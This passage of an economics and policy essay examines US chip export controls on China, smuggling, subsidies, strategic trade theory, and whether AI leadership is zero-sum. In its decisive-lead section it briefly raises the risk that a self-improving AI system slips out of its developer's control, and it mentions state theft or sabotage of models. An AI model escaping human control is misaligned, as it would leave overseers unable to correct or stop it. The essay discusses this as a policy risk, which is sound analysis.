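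Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate the 2026 trade at $11 billion or more. They infer that many of the servers contain AI chips because they cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the claim. Some of the mismatch has a legitimate explanation, since China records where goods were made and other countries record where they shipped them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers.

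Smuggling on this scale makes the controls less effective but not useless. If a third of China's compute is smuggled, removing it would turn a sixfold gap into a ninefold one, so enforcement matters about as much as the rules themselves. Buyers also pay more for smuggled chips. Epoch notes that these may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price or more, which buyers would have little reason to pay if Huawei could meet their needs.

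### Did scarcity push China towards open models?

Chinese developers also adapted to having fewer chips. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. They counted how often programmers "forked" language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, or made their own copies to work on. Around major American policy events, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap was widest around export controls that restricted compute.

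The Chinese increase is modest, at one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and its link to the chip controls is only an association. China's government had promoted open source since well before the controls, and interest in language models was growing quickly throughout the period. However, the study also found that Chinese researchers shifted after the 2022 controls towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices, which supports its interpretation.

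Releasing models openly suits a developer that is short of chips, because users supply their own computing power. It also spreads Chinese technology abroad. Jin and colleagues found that American developers quickly adopted Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, although American patents hardly mention them. Controls aimed at China's hardware may therefore have strengthened its position in software, where the United States has no comparable chokepoint.

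### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their embargo on military technology through a body called CoCom. Historians still cannot say with confidence how well it worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites Philip Hanson's judgement that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

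By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had about a thousand KGB officers working to get round the embargo by stealing foreign technology. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Pentagon calculated that such acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within about a decade. Some Western firms helped willingly. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets milling machines that made quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba did so after learning that French firms were already selling similar equipment.

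*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to the planned economy, which could not spread or commercialise the technology it obtained. Chinese firms can do both, and America's allies have more trade to lose with China than they ever had with the Soviet bloc. Both differences suggest that today's controls will lose their effect sooner. But a two-year delay, which was minor in a forty-year arms race, would be very large in AI.

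### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang and others argue that the United States should sell its chips, because customers who build on them stay dependent on them. This argument has some merit, since programmers write AI software with Nvidia's own tools, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and money.

Only programmers have that dependence, since people who use a chatbot don't know or care which chip it runs on. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800s, which complied with the export rules of the time, for its V3 and R1 models. It then released the models for anyone to run, so American hardware sales helped create a competitor to American AI services. Rhodium's transactional scenario would give the United States more leverage than outright sales do, because rented compute can be switched off if the customer's government falls out with Washington, while a purchased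 chip keeps working.

Selling chips to China could also shrink the American lead considerably. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the January 2026 licensing rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with four times the computing power of China's own output for the year. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 level. Actual shipments have been far smaller, largely because Beijing held them back. A strategy of making China dependent on American chips is unlikely to work well when Beijing turns away chips its own companies want in order to avoid that dependence. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes a broader criticism, using "hubris" to describe Washington's belief that chip design, cloud infrastructure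 and frontier research could "lock in" its advantage.

### What have the subsidies built?

The CHIPS Act has helped pay for working factories, though some of them might exist without it. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020, two years before the act passed. It later won a $6.6 billion grant towards a planned $65 billion investment, and began volume production there in late 2024. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made at the plant.

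Those wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. One firm does nearly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Intel's progress has been slower. It won up to $7.9 billion for projects in four states, but in February 2025 it postponed the first factory at its new Ohio site, originally due in 2025, to 2030 or 2031.

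The tax credit costs more than the grants. At 25 percent of the whole $65 billion, it would come to about $16 billion, more than twice TSMC's grant, and Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in July 2025. Customers also pay more. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that month that chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. That premium is perhaps best understood as insurance against losing access to Taiwan, but a few factories cover only a small part of American demand.

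### What do the policies cost everyone else?

Restricting chip exports means losing sales. By Epoch AI's count, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before Washington blocked them. Controls also invite retaliation, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concludes that China's licensing of rare earths and critical minerals has given it leverage too. That leverage comes more from refining capacity than from geology. Akimitsu found that, for minerals with reported reserves, supply is least concentrated in the ground and most concentrated at the refinery, so other countries could build their own refineries. Until they do, the danger is losing the supply altogether. Higher prices would barely matter, because these minerals make up such a small share of a finished product's cost.

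These policies can also harm countries outside the contest. Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies digital trade at George Washington University, distinguishes policies that build up a country's own AI from those that hamper foreign AI, intentionally or not. Governments can hamper foreign AI by restricting data, capital, expertise or computing power. In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), she calls this second kind of policy AI nationalism and warns that it could divide the world into AI haves and have-nots.

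In November 2026, after the new American licence rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related data centres on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. The United States introduced the rule because some of those data centres had Chinese tenants, but other customers in the region lose capacity too.

Aaronson also argues that such policies may breach trade rules. World Trade Organization (WTO) members generally cannot ban exports or tie subsidies to the use of domestic goods. There is an exception for national security, however, and the United States maintains that each country decides for itself when it applies. China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. Even a ruling in China's favour might change little, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to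 hear cases since 2019.

Countries that fear being cut off build their own compute, which duplicates equipment. Suppose ten countries each need 1,000 chips at their busiest hour and 400 on average. Separate national clusters would require 10,000 chips in total, but if the busy hours fall at different times, a shared system of 6,000 might serve all ten. In that case, independence requires 4,000 extra chips, which lose value every year even if unused. A government that has watched the United States change its export rules several times in two years may reasonably decide that independence is worth the expense.

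### Can mercantilist policy work?

The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik thinks mercantilist policies can deliver growth. In *The New Mercantilist Challenge* (2013), he observes that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all grew rapidly while protecting their home markets and subsidising their producers. He argues that close ties between state and business let the two pursue growth together, and that Asian governments often made this work, although free traders assume such ties end in favours for the well connected. Foreign consumers also gained, because subsidised exports are cheap.

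Rodrik's case for industrial policy relies heavily on good design. He argues that officials should stay close enough to firms to learn what they need, withdraw support from those that fail, and account to the public for what they spend. The CHIPS Act began with some of this discipline, such as profit-sharing, but the 15 percent charge on H20 sales had no published terms. China's record is also mixed. In 2022, investigators opened corruption cases against several executives connected with its Big Fund.

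Rodrik's examples are countries that built up their own industries and sold their products to any willing buyer. These examples are much better evidence for spending on chip factories in Arizona or Shanghai than for keeping chips or rare earths from a rival.

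## Is AI leadership zero-sum?

Withholding chips from a rival is worthwhile only if the country withholding them gains from the rival's loss. Whether it gains depends on what the two countries are competing for, because AI leadership brings several benefits and countries can share some of them.

| Prize | Kind of contest | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Income from using AI | Positive-sum | Many countries can use the same model at once |
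| Monopoly profit | Zero-sum, or negative-sum if both governments subsidise | Only a few sellers can earn it |
| Military advantage | Zero-sum, or negative-sum if both spend and neither pulls ahead | An advantage exists only in relation to a rival |
| Safety from accidents | Positive-sum if both take care, negative-sum if haste causes an accident | One country's accident can harm both |

### Income from using AI

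A hospital in Ohio that uses an AI model to read scans does not stop a hospital in Sichuan from using the same model. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) points out that a model's owner can shut people out, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one person's use does not prevent another's. Each extra user does take up some electricity and chip time.

American companies already benefit from Chinese development. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would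 take years. However, a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if relations worsen, although it may lose access to later versions. In that respect it is less dependent on China than a Chinese company that rents American chips is on the United States.

### Monopoly profit

Some products cost so much to develop that the world market has room for only one profitable maker. A government may then be able to ensure that its own firm is that maker. Economists call this strategic trade policy. Krugman (1987) illustrated it in *Is Free Trade Passé?* with an aircraft that Boeing and Airbus could each build for export.

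| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Each loses 5 | Boeing earns 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Airbus earns 100, Boeing 0 | Each earns 0 |

Boeing has a head start and commits first, so Airbus stays out and Boeing earns 100. Suppose that, before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds the aircraft, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would then make 5 even if Boeing also built (−5 + 10), so it will build. Boeing would lose money by competing, so it stays out and Airbus receives 110. Net of the subsidy, Europe gains 100 that would otherwise have gone to the United States.

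If both governments subsidise, both firms build and each makes 5, but each government has paid 10, so each country loses 5. On these numbers, if one government is firmly committed, the other does better to give way and earn nothing than to match the subsidy. Both lose if they commit at the same time, or if each expects the other to back down.

Krugman suspected that mutually harmful intervention was harder to escape in some real industries. In European telecoms equipment, each country favoured its own makers, so no maker achieved the economies of scale that supplying all of Europe would have brought. Each country preferred intervening to being the only one that held back, though all would have been better off if none had intervened.

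He ended by defending free trade as a rule of thumb, partly because governments rarely know the payoffs and lobbyists influence their choices. He also warned that new firms may enter a subsidised industry and compete away the subsidy, passing it on to foreign customers as lower prices. This objection fits AI models well because several American companies sell leading models and Chinese developers give theirs away, so a subsidy for any one of them would largely make AI cheaper for everyone. It is weaker for AI chips, because Nvidia has few serious rivals.

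### The pepper trade in 1622

*Mercantilism as Strategic Trade Policy* (Douglas Irwin, 1991) applied the same theory to Mun's own trade. In 1622 the English East India Company and its Dutch rival, the VOC, sold Asian pepper in Europe for about £83 per 1,000 lb. Irwin estimates that the same quantity cost each company £35. Yet the Dutch shipped about 2.3 million lb of pepper and the English only 1.6 million.

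Irwin attributes the difference to the VOC's charter, which gave directors 1 percent of the proceeds of each voyage. This gave them a reason to sell more pepper even when the extra sales reduced the company's profit at that day's prices. The English merchants cared only about profit. They could expect the Dutch to ship a great deal regardless, so they did best by shipping less, because more pepper would have lowered the price.

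In Irwin's model, a VOC that cared only about profit would have earned £91,400 that year instead of £109,500. The English would also have earned £91,400, instead of £77,500. The charter therefore gained the Dutch about £18,000 and cost the English about £14,000. Irwin set the directors' interest in revenue at whatever level made the model match the actual shipments, so the figures illustrate how the charter could have worked but don't prove that it did.

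An English export subsidy could have shifted more profit to England. In the model, the best subsidy would have raised English income by £38,500 after its cost, about half of the company's actual profit, and cut Dutch profits by about £57,000. The two countries together would have lost money, while European buyers would have gained as the price fell to £65. The calculation assumes that the Dutch would not have retaliated, an assumption Irwin thinks is implausible.

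The Dutch drove the English out of most of the spice islands. But the spice trade became less important later in the century, and the English, forced to turn to India, came to dominate the more profitable trade in cotton cloth. Irwin treats this as a warning to advocates of strategic trade policy, and in *Strategic Trade Policy and Mercantilist Trade Rivalries* he calls the theory "dubious" as a guide to present-day policy. Governments that compete for the most profitable layer of today's AI stack could likewise see the profits move to another layer.

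### Military advantage

Governments may refuse a profitable deal because they fear what a rival will do with its share. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states worry about such gaps because no higher authority protects them from one another. He expressed the value of a deal to a state as:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. Suppose a sale of chips is worth 10 to the United States in revenue and 15 to China in computing power. The United States then values the sale at 10 − 5k. If k is 1, the sale is still worth 5. If k exceeds 2, the United States refuses, although both countries would have gained. As k grows, the gap outweighs each country's own gain, and because a gap cannot favour both sides, the contest becomes close to zero-sum.

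The formula does not explain what makes k high or low. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to fixed preferences. Powell later linked this concern to security conditions, such as whether attack is easier than defence, according to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024). On that view, an American government has more reason to worry about chips for Chinese weapons designers than about chips for Chinese banks, but the same chips can serve both.

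In an exchange with Grieco and Powell, Duncan Snidal defended a proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. This offers little reassurance about AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

Miller thinks the debate is misconceived, because in any bargain a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. For example, the sale of an H200 may benefit both countries, but every extra dollar on the price moves money from the buyer to the seller. This explains why states haggle over deals that would benefit them both, but it does not show that they should reject those deals.

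Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, makes the more damaging criticism that Grieco overlooked what happens without a deal. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The same reasoning applies to AI accidents. Suppose the deal above were a safety agreement, again worth 10 and 15, and that without it both countries expected an accident that would cause each a loss of 100. The United States would then accept unless 10 − 5k fell below −100, which happens only when k exceeds 22. Two governments that deeply distrust each other could still want the same safety agreement, provided they agreed about the danger.

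### Why chips look rivalrous and adoption does not

Officials often call an entire technology "strategic" without saying which part of it a rival could take away. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula for deciding which assets deserve the word:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

An externality is a benefit or harm that the firms involved ignore because it falls on others. Nationalization is the degree to which nations compete over that benefit or harm. Because the factors are multiplied together, even a very important asset scores low if its benefits spread easily to rivals, as those of basic medical research do.

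Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of strategic asset. Cumulative assets, such as aircraft engines, are hard for newcomers to make because the leaders have experience and scale. Infrastructure assets, such as railways in the nineteenth century, raise productivity across the whole economy. Dependency assets have few suppliers and few substitutes, so an enemy can cut them off. In the First World War, for example, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives.

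Their examples of dependency assets include integrated circuits, or chips. Advanced AI chips also have the high barriers to entry of a cumulative asset. They are also rivalrous in the everyday sense, since a chip in use in Shanghai cannot serve a customer in Chicago.

The general adoption of AI, like the building of railways, is mostly not zero-sum. A rival may resent it because it can make a country richer and eventually stronger, but an American factory that uses AI well takes no capacity away from a Chinese one. A government that wants to lead in adoption therefore needs to help its own firms and gains little by obstructing foreign ones. Krugman similarly concluded that research creates a conflict between countries only when the knowledge stays at home, as it may when engineers in one valley learn from each other in person. Published AI methods and downloadable models cross borders much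 more easily.

### The decisive-lead argument

The best case for treating AI as zero-sum allows that most uses of it are not. It has three premises:

1. Recursive self-improvement is near.
2. It will give the first country to achieve it a decisive advantage.
3. A large lead in compute can secure that first place.

If all three hold, a few months' lead could settle the balance of power for a very long time, and lost chip sales would matter little by comparison. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Anthropic and many China hawks, who think the United States has limited time to use its compute lead. Anthropic also makes the safety argument described earlier, that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows too.

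According to Rhodium, Jensen Huang and others reply that self-improvement is another normal step in AI development, so they reject the second premise. They also argue that tighter controls would speed up the development of China's own chip industry, which would weaken the third premise.

The first premise has good support. Rhodium says that full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be close. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

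There is much less evidence about the second premise, because nobody has yet seen full self-improvement. The argument for it relies on compounding growth. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, nine months behind. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the United States leads by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.75). If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same nine-month gap becomes a factor of 512 (2^9).

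The example assumes that China cannot copy American advances any faster than before, although distillation and theft may let it do so. It also assumes that capability turns into power quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take automated AI research seriously but expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. An army must still test, buy and learn to use a new weapon, however fast an AI system designs it. But a few applications, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, might need very little reorganisation.

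The third premise is plausible but uncertain. So far, a large advantage in compute has given the United States a lead of only months in models. Compute could matter more once AI systems do the research, because chips would then run the researchers as well as their experiments. A country with seven times its rival's compute could run seven times as many automated researchers, but researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of their number, sevenfold compute would make research about 2.6 times as fast as the rival's. The twelvefold gap that Rhodium projects under strict enforcement would make it about 3.5 times as fast, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage.

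Defenders of the argument don't need to be certain of it. If it had even a one-in-ten chance of being right, a cautious government might go to great lengths to avoid coming second. But a cautious government must also consider that self-improvement might go badly wrong, and that coming first is no benefit if the winner cannot control what it has built. Believing that a lead would be decisive is also dangerous, because if Beijing thinks it is about to lose permanently, it has much stronger reasons to steal models, sabotage data centres or cut its own safety testing.

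### Is it a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong think "race" is the wrong description of the contest. They compare it to the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau in which hunters can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. In AI, the stag represents commercial development that benefits both countries, as well as the prevention of shared mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat the other poses.

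Cooperation is the best outcome for everyone in a stag hunt, but it is risky. Suppose two hunters each get 4 points if they catch the stag together, 3 for a rabbit, and nothing for waiting for the stag alone. Hunting the stag is then the better choice only if a hunter thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to join, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. Two hunters who prefer the stag may still end up with rabbits because neither trusts the other enough. This is why Babic and Wong call for transparency and international institutions that can settle disputes.

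The stag hunt argument rests on the fact that AI models are excludable but not rivalrous. That step is weak, because whether a situation is a stag hunt depends on its payoffs. A hunter must have nothing to gain by deserting a partner who keeps his word. Suppose instead that a country could gain more by secretly pressing ahead while its rival slowed down than by slowing down too. It would then do better to press ahead whatever it expected its rival to do, and trust alone would not help. The two governments would need inspections, or penalties large enough to remove the temptation.

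So the stag hunt is a reasonable model for sharing information about dangerous failures, where cheating brings little benefit, but a poor one for an agreement to slow the most advanced AI development if the decisive-lead argument is right. In that case, even the prospect of dealing with each other again may not keep countries cooperating. Miller notes that when one player can eliminate the other, there is no next round in which to punish a cheat.

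### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started on the easier kind of agreement. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A country loses little by keeping such a channel open, even if it doubts that the other will always use it.

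The November meeting in Shenzhen produced vaguer results. Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, as reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Days earlier, Washington had issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres.

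Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approves its targets.
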